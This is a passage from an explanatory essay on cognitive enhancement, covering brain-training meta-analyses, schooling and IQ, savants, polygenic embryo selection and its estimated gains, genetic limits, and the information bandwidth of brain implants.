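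Supporters of training reply that an average can hide programmes that work. *How to build better memory training games* lists studies that found gains in reasoning, and suggests that the conflicting results may come from different training schedules, tests and trainees. The zero variation between studies in Sala's analysis counts against the idea that one kind of programme succeeds where others fail. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because a programme could help some people and not others without making results differ between studies. But anyone who argues that training helps only some people needs to predict who will benefit, and then show that they do.

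Music is the most contested case. *Near and far transfer*, a reply to an earlier meta-analysis by Sala and Fernand Gobet, reanalysed their data and found a significant effect of musical training. It argues that they had left out some near-transfer results for the music groups but not for the control groups. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala still described the overall conclusion as "crystal-clear" and the field's optimism as unrealistic. They are probably right about the average, but they are a little more confident than such small trials justify. The typical group in Sala's data had about 20 members, and the team calculated that a trial would need about 175 per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 SD.

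Most of these experiments could therefore have missed a real but weak effect. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, people typically improve by about 0.8 SD on the trained task, 0.3 SD on similar tasks and less than 0.1 SD on dissimilar ones. If gains spread at the rate in the mutualism simulation described earlier, a gain of 0.8 SD in one ability would raise others by only 0.13 SD. A trial would need roughly 900 people per group to detect that reliably.

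People improved by 0.8 SD on the task they practised but by only 0.3 SD on similar tasks, so most of their progress must have been skill at that particular task. Their working memory capacity cannot have grown by more than about 0.3 SD. Even if the entire correlation of .7 reflected an effect of working memory on reasoning, we should then expect reasoning to improve by only about 0.2 SD. The trials are therefore good evidence that a few weeks of practice won't make someone more intelligent, but weaker evidence about an implant that doubled working memory capacity, because none of the trainees had an increase that large.

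Transfer may also depend on which ability is trained first. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer*, cite an experiment in which n-back training improved people's syntax processing more than syntax practice improved their working memory. They consider two explanations: training a broadly useful ability might help narrower ones that depend on it, or a demanding task might exercise everything that an easier one requires. They warn that single reports like this often have too few participants. If the pattern is real, the order in which a customer at the Center for Mind Design bought her enhancements would matter, and Human Calculator would be a poor first purchase on either explanation.

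### Why schooling is different

Twenty sessions of n-back training take about 10 to 13 hours, while a school year takes many hundreds, spread over reading, mathematics, science and other subjects. Schooling does raise intelligence test scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets with more than 600,000 people in total.

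They could not simply compare people with more and less schooling, because children with higher scores tend to stay in school longer. They therefore used only studies that dealt with this problem in one of the following ways.

| Whom the studies compared | IQ points per extra year of education |
| --- | --- |
| People with similar earlier test scores but different amounts of education | 1.2 |
| People who did or did not have to stay longer after a change in the law | 2.1 |
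| Children born just before or just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 |

The average was about 3.4 points. The rows differ widely, and the highest figure comes from children, whose tests may be close to what they have just been learning. Still, all three methods show gains, and their weaknesses are different. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also found gains in every broad category of ability they examined, and these persisted into old age, a record that no brain-training programme comes close to.

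School may improve particular skills without raising g. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) tested this in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* They used data from 1,091 Scottish people born in 1936, who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took a varied set of tests at about 70. They compared three models, all of which took account of the scores at age 11. The model that fit best related education only to particular tests, while the other two related it to later scores only through g, or to both g and particular tests.

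The study covers one cohort, and the team observed differences in education rather than assigning anyone to stay at school. But the result helps explain the contrast with brain training. School may produce a broad gain simply because it teaches many subjects. Reading helps on vocabulary tests and mathematics helps on number series, even if neither makes a pupil better at thinking in general. Such gains might be just as useful to the customer as a higher g, but she would have to acquire them separately and could not expect the first few to produce the rest.

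We also can't multiply 3.4 points by the number of extra years she is willing to study, because the estimates mostly concern one additional year within ordinary schooling. It isn't clear that a second or tenth extra year would have as large an effect. Neither schooling nor the memory training has made anyone superhuman across many fields, so we have no direct evidence about how abilities would interact at that level.

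### A remarkable memory in an otherwise ordinary mind

Some people have exceptional abilities that they did not set out to acquire. The most famous is probably Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian journalist whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied for decades and described in *The Mind of a Mnemonist*. Shereshevsky could memorise long lists of words or numbers and sometimes repeat them correctly many years later. Sounds and words gave him vivid sensations of colour, texture and taste, which seem to have helped him remember.

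Shereshevsky's mental images also got in his way. He found it hard to follow prose when each word brought up an image that distracted him from the whole, and he had trouble with metaphors and abstract ideas. He also had difficulty remembering faces because their expressions kept changing. Luria described him memorising a table whose rows ran 1234, 2345, 3456 and so on. He learned it as he would have learned random digits, apparently without noticing the pattern that would have made the task trivial for anyone else.

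Shereshevsky's memory was more general than Faloon's, whose skill never extended beyond digits. But when Chase and Ericsson tested Faloon on a table of 50 digits that Luria had used, he matched Shereshevsky's times after about six months of practice and was substantially faster after a year and a half. So very different minds can produce an exceptional score. No one reported that Faloon had difficulty with metaphors, which suggests that Shereshevsky's problems came from how he remembered rather than how much. However, Luria's book describes only one man, and we do not know what he would have been like with an ordinary memory.

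Researchers have better evidence about people with highly superior autobiographical memory. Given almost any date since their childhood, they can say what day of the week it was, what they did and often what was in the news. LePort and colleagues (2012) compared 11 of them with people of similar age and the same sex. The 11 were far better at recalling personal and public events and their dates. But they did about as well as the comparison group on most standard laboratory memory tests, so their exceptional ability did not extend to memory in general, let alone to reasoning.

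People with highly superior autobiographical memory were, overall, as susceptible to false memories as controls. *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals* (Patihis and colleagues, 2013) reports tests of 20 such people and 38 controls, using methods that reliably produce false memories. In one, people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and later believe they also saw "sleep". In another, they look at photographs of an event and then read a description that contains mistakes, some of which end up in their memories of the photographs. The experimenters also suggested to people that they had seen news footage that does not exist.

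A customer who bought an exceptional memory might reasonably expect it to be more accurate as well as more detailed, and she might trust her recollections more. But her brain could still reconstruct the past as usual, from a mixture of what happened and what seems likely, in which case she would have many more correct memories but be no better at recognising the wrong ones.

### What savants can and cannot tell us

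Savants seem to be the clearest examples of a mind with one superhuman ability. In 2015, the psychiatrist Darold Treffert and David Rebedew published a preliminary report on a registry of 319 savants from 33 countries. About 90% had been savants from early life, and the rest had developed their skills after a brain injury or disease. Of the first group, 75% were autistic. Music was the most common main skill, followed by art, memory, mathematics and calendar calculation (naming the weekday for a given date). Across the registry, 45% had more than one skill.

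These figures cover only people whom someone thought worth reporting, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such skills are. The registry has a category for extrasensory perception, which suggests that it includes some untested claims. Estimates of how common savant skills are among autistic people evidently depend on how exceptional a skill must be to count. Treffert often said that about one autistic person in ten had savant skills. Howlin and colleagues (2009), who combined parents' reports with test scores in a group of 137 autistic people, found that more than a quarter had either a savant skill or an exceptional result on some part of an intelligence test.

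Kim Peek, the savant who inspired the main character in the film *Rain Man*, knew thousands of books by heart and could answer questions about history, geography, sport, music and many other subjects. He was born without the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Treffert and Christensen reported in 2005 that his overall IQ was 87, with some subtest scores in the superior range and others in the range of intellectual disability. An overall score is almost useless for describing someone with such uneven abilities. Peek's knowledge was broad in the sense that it covered many subjects, but he could not use it to look after himself, and he relied on his father for everyday tasks such as dressing.

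Psychologists disagree about whether such skills grow at the expense of other abilities. A British girl called Nadia drew remarkably realistic horses from the age of about three, when she had hardly any language. As she learned to speak, she largely stopped drawing in that way. Some psychologists took this as a sign that the two abilities had competed. Treffert thought Nadia was an exception. In his experience, encouraging a savant's talent usually helped with language, social skills and independence, and the talent survived. Neither view is based on a controlled experiment. A teacher who encourages a child's music also gives the child attention, practice and company, any of which could explain the other improvements.

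People have objected to the label "savant". The original term, "idiot savant", was insulting, and many who dropped "idiot" still assumed that the talent was a strange exception in a defective mind. The psychiatrist Laurent Mottron and his colleagues have argued that savant skills grow out of strengths in perception and pattern detection that are common in autism. If so, the skill is part of how the person thinks generally, and listing talents separately from deficits misdescribes it. The label also obscures how much savants practice. Many spend thousands of hours on their interests, as other experts do.

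The same objection limits what we can learn about enhancement from savants. A savant's talent usually developed along with a disability and an unusual brain, rather than being added to an ordinary person, and nobody can compare the savant with an otherwise identical person who lacks the talent. Peek's case therefore does not show that Human Calculator would leave its buyer unable to dress herself. Savants do show that a person can have an extraordinary ability for decades without the others catching up, which would be surprising if one great strength were enough to improve the rest. Schneider calls an AI with similarly uneven abilities a "savant system", and the comparison covers only that unevenness.

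### Can a savant skill be switched on?

The Australian scientist Allan Snyder thought that everyone's brain takes in the kind of detail that savants use, but that most people can't get at it because the brain passes on only a meaningful summary. We see a horse where Nadia may have seen lines and shading. He reasoned that, if this were right, disrupting the part of the brain that produces the summary should release savant-like skills in ordinary people.

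In 2003, Snyder's team used magnetic pulses to disturb activity in the front of the left temporal lobe in 11 volunteers. Four drew differently afterwards, and two became better at noticing small errors in a text, such as a repeated word. Robyn Young and colleagues tried a similar procedure with 17 people in 2004 and reported savant-like improvements in five. Snyder's group then tried a task with a clearer right answer, briefly showing 12 people between 50 and 150 dots and asking how many there were. Ten of the 12 guessed more accurately after the pulses.

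Later experiments used a weak electric current in place of magnetic pulses. Chi and Snyder (2011) had 60 people practise correcting false sums made of matchsticks, then gave them one that needed a different kind of solution. About 60% of those who received the current in the predicted direction solved it, compared with 20% of those who received a sham treatment. Aihara and colleagues (2017), however, stimulated the right temporal lobe and found no significant effect on insight in word problems, although their procedure and task differed too much for this to be a direct test of Chi and Snyder's result.

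The evidence for this striking claim is thin. The early experiments were very small and looked for several kinds of improvement, so some people were likely to do better at something by chance. Judging whether a drawing has become more savant-like is also largely subjective. Large independent replications would settle the matter, but the evidence still comes mostly from small studies. The improvements were also modest. Guessing the number of dots more accurately for an hour is a much smaller feat than multiplying eight-digit numbers, and no pulse could supply the thousands of facts that Peek had learned.

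Snyder's theory also implies that gaining the skill would weaken some of the customer's other abilities. In his account, the brain suppresses detail in favour of a summary, which people need to recognise things quickly and to think about what they mean. A device that gave her access to the detail by weakening the summary would make her worse at both, unless she could turn it off.

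## How far could general ability be raised by biology?

In the training experiments, people who practised one mental task gained little on others. Genetic methods start instead from differences in DNA between people with high and low scores on intelligence tests. A genetic change that raised someone's g would improve their scores on every test, including tests it was not designed to improve.

This could work even if g is not a single thing in the brain. Van der Maas and colleagues may be right that g arises because separate abilities strengthen one another as they develop. In that case, the genes associated with high scores would raise some abilities directly, and those would strengthen the others during development, as already happens in bright children. The resulting person would be much like others who already exist, so the usual correlations between abilities are a better guide here than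 they were for an implant.

However, the gain can only be as general as the test used to find the genes. If researchers use a single test with a loading of .7 on g, a genetic change that raises the test score by 1 SD should raise g by about 0.7 SD. About half of the gain on the test would come from skills specific to it. Many studies use years of education instead of a test, and education also depends on persistence, health and family money.

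Most of these methods work on embryos, so the customer at the Center for Mind Design could buy them for a future child but not for herself.

### Choosing the best of ten embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and transfer one or more of the resulting embryos to the womb. Embryo selection adds a genetic test, in which a clinic takes a few cells from each embryo and reads its DNA at many places where people commonly differ. Each of these differences, or variants, has a tiny statistical association with IQ, which researchers estimate from data on very large numbers of adults. Adding up the estimated effects of an embryo's variants gives a polygenic score, a prediction of its future IQ. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

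How much they should expect to gain depends on the number of embryos, n, and on R², the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains in the population:

expected gain = i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

The 15 converts the result to IQ points. As the geneticist Sasha Gusev explains in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, R² is halved because the genetic variance among siblings is half that in the population. The term i(n) is how many SDs the best of n embryos is expected to be above their average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. It grows slowly because each new embryo is less likely to exceed the best one so far as the batch gets larger.

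In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom calculated how large the gains from embryo selection could be. They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. In the formula, this corresponds to a score that explains half of the variance in IQ, far more than any score could at the time. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated ten million couples.

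| Selection | Greatest gain in IQ points |
| --- | --- |
| Best of 2 | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | under 65 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | under 130 |

Karavani and colleagues got much lower figures in 2019 using existing polygenic scores. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* describes how they paired the genomes of unrelated people and simulated the embryos each virtual couple might have. The best of ten embryos had a predicted IQ about 3 points above the average of the ten, and the best of five was about 2.5 points above average.

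The two results don't conflict. Almost all of the difference comes from R², and the same is true of two other estimates. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen argued that common variants could explain at least 33% of the variance in IQ. Gusev put the limit at 14% and credited current scores with 4.9%. The formula gives these gains:

| Share of IQ variance explained | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
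| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.9% (current scores, according to Gusev) | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 14% (Gusev's limit) | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 33% (Branwen's estimate) | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50% (Shulman and Bostrom's assumption) | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

### Why do the estimates of genetic influence differ?

Family studies suggest that genes strongly influence IQ. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) gives IQ correlations of .77 for identical twins raised apart, .47 for ordinary siblings raised together and .05 for unrelated children raised in the same adoptive family. Stephen Hsu, a physicist who later co-founded a company that screens embryos, concluded that genes probably account for more than half of the variance in IQ among people who grow up in good conditions.

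Gusev's 14% comes from a study that compared the DNA of siblings. Parents give their children a home as well as genes, so a variant that happens to be more common in well-educated families will be associated with high test scores even if it has no effect on a child's brain. Comparing siblings removes most of this misleading association because they share a home. It is also the right comparison for choosing among embryos, since they are siblings too.

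The gap between 14% and more than half may exist because studies of common variants miss the effects of rare ones, because the short tests in large studies measure intelligence poorly, or because twin studies overestimate the effect of genes. So 14% is a sensible limit for scores that use common variants and tests like these, but better data could raise it.

A reader commenting on the website of the magazine Aporia reported that an online calculator from the company Herasight gave a gain of about 7 IQ points for the best of ten embryos. By the formula, the company's score would have to explain about 18% of the variance to produce that gain, which is above Gusev's limit. That is possible if Herasight uses better data or corrects for errors in the tests, but the estimate could also be too optimistic. Independent researchers could check it convincingly by testing the score on adult siblings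 whose IQs they had measured.

The evidence so far comes mostly from models. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes polygenic embryo screening as experimental, with little data on clinical outcomes. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, from 2026, reports that the screening is not part of standard care and that professional societies have warned it is not ready. According to Branwen, the first child selected with a polygenic score was born in 2020, so it will be many years before anyone can compare the adult IQs of many such children with those of their siblings.

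Real parents would also gain less than the tables suggest. They typically have about five embryos, and the best may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Branwen modelled these losses using records from two groups of IVF patients. For a 2016 score that should have given a gain of 3 points with ten embryos, he expected an average gain of only 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Chance matters a lot too. Even with a score at Gusev's limit, another embryo from the same batch of ten would have become a cleverer adult than the chosen one about one time in three, assuming that siblings' IQs correlate at .47.

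### Several generations in a laboratory

In Shulman and Bostrom's table, selecting the best of a thousand embryos once would raise IQ by at most 24 points, while five rounds of selecting the best of ten could raise it by up to 65. Repeated selection can raise IQ more because crossing the best embryos from different families produces new combinations of genes to select from in the next round.

Five human generations of ordinary breeding would take more than a century. Iterated embryo selection, which Carl Shulman first described in 2009 according to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, would avoid the wait. Laboratory staff would choose embryos with high scores, extract stem cells from them and turn those cells into sperm and eggs. They would then combine the sperm and eggs into new embryos and repeat the process, and only the last embryos would become children. Shulman and Bostrom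 allowed six months or less for the cells to mature, so ten rounds could take about five years.

To avoid inbreeding, the laboratory would need either many donors at the start or a lot of extra selection against harmful recessive variants. With many donors, a child might be only distantly related to the people who raised it. Branwen suggests crossing the final embryos with the parents' own cells, but this would undo much of the gain.

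Nobody has carried out this cycle in humans, and the missing steps are difficult. According to the EA Forum, the main obstacle is making sperm and eggs from embryonic stem cells. Sperm and eggs need both the right DNA and the right epigenetic state, the pattern of chemical marks that helps control which genes are active. The body normally resets these marks when it makes sperm and eggs, and an embryo with the wrong marks may not develop properly. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen calls producing cells in the right state the main bottleneck and adds that scientists do not yet fully understand what that state is.

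Other proposals would get around the small number of eggs or change the DNA directly. Branwen is the source for the estimates below, except for adult brain editing, where the source is Benson-Tilsen. Branwen's account mostly reflects the technology as it was in 2016 and 2017.

| Method | Possible gain | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing among a few embryos | under 0.5 SD | few eggs |
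| Choosing among hundreds of embryos | 1–2 SD in practice | making eggs from other cells |
| Choosing individual sperm and eggs | about 2 SD | reading their DNA without destroying them |
| Iterated embryo selection | many SDs | turning embryos into sperm and eggs repeatedly |
| Editing an embryo | no known limit | finding the right variants and making many safe edits |
| Building a whole genome | as much as genes allow | cost and errors |
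| Editing an adult's brain cells | 2–3 SD at best | reaching enough cells safely |

Editing could give every embryo the same improvements, as *Embryo Editing* (2016) points out, and the parents would not need a large batch. But editing requires more knowledge than selection. A polygenic score can use a variant that merely tends to be inherited along with the one that affects the brain. Editing only the first variant would achieve nothing, so researchers must first find the one that has the effect.

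The number of edits is also a problem, since each variant has a tiny effect. In a simple model that Hsu uses, raising a trait by 7 SD would take more than 200 correct edits. Branwen wrote that editing could not make more than a few changes at the time, but he has since called his 2016 analysis obsolete, pointing to a 2025 paper by Visscher and colleagues on editing many variants at once. Better tools would allow more edits, but researchers would still need to know which variants to change.

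Adult brain editing is the only method in the table that the customer could use on herself. The editing tools can damage DNA, and they would have to reach a large share of her brain cells. Many of the relevant genes have most of their effect while the brain is developing, and she is already past some of the periods when learning is easiest. Benson-Tilsen therefore considers a gain of 2 or 3 SD an optimistic ceiling. That would still be 30 to 45 IQ points, far more than anyone has achieved with training.

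### How could a weak prediction produce 50 IQ points?

Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people who are 7 SD above average, because he thinks making AI safe is too hard for the people alive today. He would not aim higher, since every further change to how humans develop adds risk. He estimates that polygenic scores are already good enough to show what genome to aim for.

A large enough increase in a polygenic score can have a large average effect on IQ even if the score predicts any one person's IQ poorly. The score Benson-Tilsen cites explains only about 12% of the variance in IQ, but its correlation with IQ is the square root of that share, or about 0.35. Raising the score by 1 SD of its own should therefore raise IQ by about 0.35 SD, and raising it by 10 SD should raise IQ by about 3.5 SD. Benson-Tilsen rounds the correlation down to a third, which gives 3.3 SD, or 50 IQ points.

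Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the polygenic score by only about 1.1 SD, because siblings differ less than unrelated people do. Raising it by 10 SD would take at least nine rounds, even if each round worked as well as the first. Benson-Tilsen hopes for a faster route, in which laboratories would select among cells as they divide to form sperm or eggs. He estimates that this would cost very roughly $100,000 and take a few months, if somebody develops the necessary technique.

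His target is also about twice as far away as this calculation reaches, because selection would have to raise the polygenic score by about 20 SD to raise IQ by 7 SD. And some of the 12% may reflect the homes in which people grew up, which changing a child's DNA would not change. If only Gusev's 4.9% comes from the child's own genes, the correlation is 0.22, and raising the score by 10 SD would add 33 points, not 50. That would still take an average person to IQ 133, so the main doubts are whether anyone could raise the score that much safely and whether its relationship with IQ would hold that far out.

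### Could existing genes produce a mind beyond von Neumann's?

John von Neumann made important contributions to mathematics, physics, computing and game theory, and the Nobel laureates who knew him were in awe of how fast he thought. Hsu believes combinations of existing human genes could produce people as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person.

Hsu starts from the large number of genetic variants that influence intelligence. Suppose there are 10,000, each with a good and a bad version, and that their effects are equal and simply add up. Most people have a mixture whose effects largely cancel out, and one SD of the trait corresponds to roughly √10,000, or 100, extra good versions. If von Neumann was 6 SD above average, he had about 600 more good versions than the average person. Someone with all the good versions would have thousands more, and Hsu puts the total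 range at about 100 SD.

That figure is too high on Hsu's own assumptions. He thinks the bad versions are mostly the rarer ones, and in his more detailed example each has a frequency of 10%. The average person then lacks only 1,000 of the 10,000 good versions. One SD is about 30 versions, so there is room for roughly 33 SD of improvement, which is still enough to go well beyond von Neumann. Nobody with all 10,000 good versions has ever been born because the chance of inheriting them all by luck is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷.

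Plant and animal breeders have produced changes on this scale. In a maize experiment that Hsu cites, more than 100 generations of selection produced a high-oil strain and a low-oil strain whose oil content differed by about 32 of the original SDs. That figure combines the changes in both directions. Farm hens lay almost one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild chickens. So selection can take a trait far beyond its natural range, but oil content and egg laying are not much like intelligence, which depends on many parts of the brain working together.

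Shulman and Bostrom were more cautious, and estimated that combining all the favourable variants with additive effects could add more than 100 IQ points, but fewer than 300 because of diminishing returns. Even 100 points would take an average person beyond von Neumann's supposed +6 SD.

### Why genetic gains might stop adding up

Hsu's argument depends on the effects of genes adding up, and they might not. Two variants could be helpful separately but harmful together, or one might help only people who have the other. Hsu accepts that genes interact in complicated ways, but he argues that most differences between people are still close to additive. If harmful variants are rare, few people have any given pair, so an interaction between the two can explain little of the variation in the population. Dairy cattle breeders also get good predictions from models that add up effects.

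The argument is also reassuring about enhanced people when only pairs of genes are considered. If each bad version has a frequency of 10%, then for any two genes 81% of people have the good version of both, and they are evidently fine. The argument is less reassuring about thousands of genes at once, because no one has ever had all the good versions together. We therefore have no evidence about what such a brain would need to grow, or whether it would work.

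A departure from additivity could also be too small to detect today but matter a great deal for larger improvements. Suppose that a genetic improvement of x SD actually raises IQ by x − 0.02x² SD. At 2 SD, the loss is about 1 IQ point, which researchers could easily miss. At 7 SD, it is 15 points. At 25 SD, the person would have gained 12.5 SD, and further improvements would stop helping. This is only an illustration, and the real curve might bend much sooner or hardly at all. Even with the curve assumed here, Hsu's qualitative claim would hold, because the peak is about twice as far above average as his estimate for von Neumann.

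The estimated effects of particular variants are also uncertain. Gusev describes an analysis of British data that compared the effects of variants in children with the effects associated with the same variants in their parents. For cognitive ability, the two had a correlation of −.59. Taken literally, this means that variants that help a child think better tend to go with worse results when the parents carry them. Gusev doubts this interpretation and suspects confounding that researchers do not yet understand. An unexplained correlation this strong is a good reason not to push a polygenic score 10 or 20 SD beyond the data used to build it.

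Predicting cognitive ability from DNA has been harder than Hsu expected. In 2014, he expected researchers to manage it within ten years and estimated that they would need data from about a million people. A decade later, the score that Benson-Tilsen considered good enough explained only about 12% of the variance. Hsu may still have been right about the amount of data, because the largest studies have recorded education far more often than scores on a good intelligence test.

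Selection for intelligence could also change other traits. A report in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, described in USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized*, warns that the same gene often influences many traits. Branwen is more optimistic, because the variants that go with higher intelligence tend to go with less disease. But his evidence comes from ordinary people, in whom each variant has a small effect. A weak link between intelligence and some disorder would hardly matter for a gain of 3 points but could be serious for a gain of 100. Laying hens illustrate the problem. Many have fragile bones, partly because so much of their calcium goes into eggshells.

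### Why has evolution not already done it?

Algernon's law is named after a mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. In the story, surgeons greatly increase the intelligence of the mouse and then of a man, and both later lose what they gained. As Benson-Tilsen states the law, if evolution could have made some change to the human brain but did not, the change does not help people leave more descendants. So if being cleverer is an advantage in itself, an easy way to become cleverer must have some hidden drawback.

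Bostrom and Anders Sandberg (2009) turned this idea into a practical test in *The Wisdom of Nature*. They ask of any proposed enhancement why humans have not already evolved that way. If nobody has a good answer, we should suspect that the enhancement won't work or will do harm. They describe three kinds of good answer:

- Conditions have changed. A brain that needed more energy could be fatal during a famine but would cost a modern person an extra snack.
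- Evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, while people also want other things. Someone might gladly accept a smaller family in exchange for greater insight.
- Evolution could not produce the change. It has no way to make electronic parts, for example, and it cannot pass through a harmful intermediate stage to reach a better design.

Removing rare harmful variants passes this test well. Every child is born with dozens of new mutations, and natural selection is slow to remove the mildly harmful ones. Everyone therefore carries many of them, and a laboratory could remove them faster than evolution. If Hsu is right that most of the variants that lower intelligence are rare, a large part of his proposed gain would come from removing them.

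We should be more suspicious of genetic variants where both versions have been common for thousands of years. If one version made people cleverer with no drawback, we would expect it to have replaced the other. That version may have had a drawback that no longer matters, such as a need for more food. But it may instead increase the risk of mental illness or infertility, which parents would still want to avoid. Researchers couldn't tell which is true from a variant's effect on test scores, so they would have to check each variant for side effects.

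The heuristic gives no figure for how far enhancement can go, but it suggests that gains will become riskier as simple repairs run out. Reaching +7 SD might take more than repairs. Benson-Tilsen argues that evolution's limits leave several ways to raise intelligence further, including stronger selection than humans ever experienced in nature. This is plausible, but stronger selection would also strengthen any side effects.

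### Does more ability keep making a difference?

Some psychologists have suggested that extra intelligence stops mattering above some threshold, often an IQ of about 120. If so, trying to raise it far beyond that by biology would be wasted effort. The best-known test of the idea is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971. Its researchers gave the SAT, a university admissions test, to children of about 12. Bright children all get nearly full marks on tests for their own age, but the SAT was hard enough to separate them.

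Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) followed 1,975 of these people, all in the top 1% for their age when first tested, for more than 20 years. According to Hsu, those in the top quarter by early score were much more likely than those in the bottom quarter to earn a doctorate, publish a literary or scientific work, register a patent or get a permanent post at a research university. The top 1% starts at an IQ of 135, so even the bottom quarter was well above the proposed threshold.

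Staying in education longer does not seem to fully explain why high scorers did better. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) compared 1,586 participants by highest degree and found that, at the bachelor's, master's and doctoral levels, those with higher early scores in mathematics were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. High scorers may still have benefited from getting into better universities. Their early scores may also reflect interest in mathematics or support from parents, which a genetic change to g might not provide.

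It is less clear how far up the scale the results reach. Hsu puts the top quarter at about 1 in 10,000 of the population or above. The top quarter of the top 1% would ordinarily start at 1 in 400, or an IQ of about 142, so his figure is right only if the study recruited unusually many children from the extreme. He also cites the psychologist Anne Roe, who tested 64 eminent scientists for a 1952 book and found median scores around 4 standard deviations above the mean in both mathematical and verbal ability. But Roe tested only people who had already succeeded, so we can't learn from her results how many people with the same scores never became eminent.

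Some of these outcomes are also competitive. A university has a limited number of permanent posts, and a candidate can win one by being slightly better than the others. If every candidate gained 50 IQ points, there would be no more posts than before. Patents and publications are better evidence that ability helps people produce something new, although they are crude measures of how valuable it is. Overall, more ability still seems to help between IQ 135 and roughly 150. The target of +7 SD is 55 points higher, and no long-term study has followed anyone at that level.

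## Do implants and AI assistants make a person more capable overall?

Unlike most genetic methods, an implant or an AI assistant could help the customer at the Center for Mind Design herself, and could give her access to more information and computing power than any brain contains. Her improvement would depend on how much of this she could use.

### Why merge with a machine?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most ambitious case in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and its 2024 sequel. He describes the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers in which higher levels handle more abstract ideas. In his view, our ancestors became capable of language and science when their neocortex grew and gained levels. He expects tiny robots to connect the neocortex to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, adding levels outside the skull. Unlike Human Calculator, these levels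 would take part in everything the customer thought about. He expects human intelligence to have grown a millionfold by 2045.

Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, makes the narrower argument that people communicate too slowly. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister quote him as saying that "we have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow, and that a fast link to the brain would let people live in symbiosis with AI. His argument assumes that people have far more to communicate than their hands and voices can convey.

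Bostrom thinks implants are unlikely to produce superintelligence. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of his book, gives three of his reasons: implants carry substantial health risks, they would have to compete with the excellent senses we already have, and the brain is probably limited in other ways. One optic nerve can carry up to 100 million bits a second, according to Zheng and Meister. A reader who finds a chemistry textbook difficult already receives the words fast enough, so a faster connection to her brain would not help her understand them.

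Bostrom's objection to downloading the chemistry itself is that each brain represents concepts in its own way, so there is no standard format for a file of someone else's knowledge. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (Jiang, 2026) describes a further problem with physical skills, which is that a pattern of activity copied from a pianist's brain would have to match the customer's own hands, muscles and sense of touch. Stimulating her brain might help her learn faster, but she would still need to practise.

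### Is human thought limited to ten bits a second?

Bostrom's point about eyes and screens concerns information going into the brain, while Musk complains mainly about information going out. Zheng and Meister tried to measure both in bits, counting only differences that mattered to the task. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

An expert typist produces about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Hitting the keys harder doesn't raise this rate, because the text stays the same.

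Slow fingers don't seem to be the cause. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one provides about 65 bits. One champion studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which is a rate of 11.8 bits a second, although his hands were doing very little. Zheng and Meister therefore predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and that he could just as well use a telephone.

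Their own figures range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025), which compares human language with animal communication, puts speech at about 39 bits a second when counting sounds and about 13 when counting words. Even 50 bits a second would be only five times the headline figure. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* quotes Musk as expecting to beat existing implant records "by orders of magnitude".

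Others object that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious control of standing and walking would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, likewise calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, if 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions and change them ten times a second. A fast implant could use such signals to make a robotic arm feel like part of the body. That would be valuable, though Angle's company has a commercial interest in saying so, and it would not make anyone a better reasoner. Sauerbrei found Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

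Jiang is more cautious because all these measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. They can't rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that never reaches the hands. Even if that stream exists, an implant that read more of the brain would also pick up words the customer had considered and rejected. She would need time to choose which ones to send.

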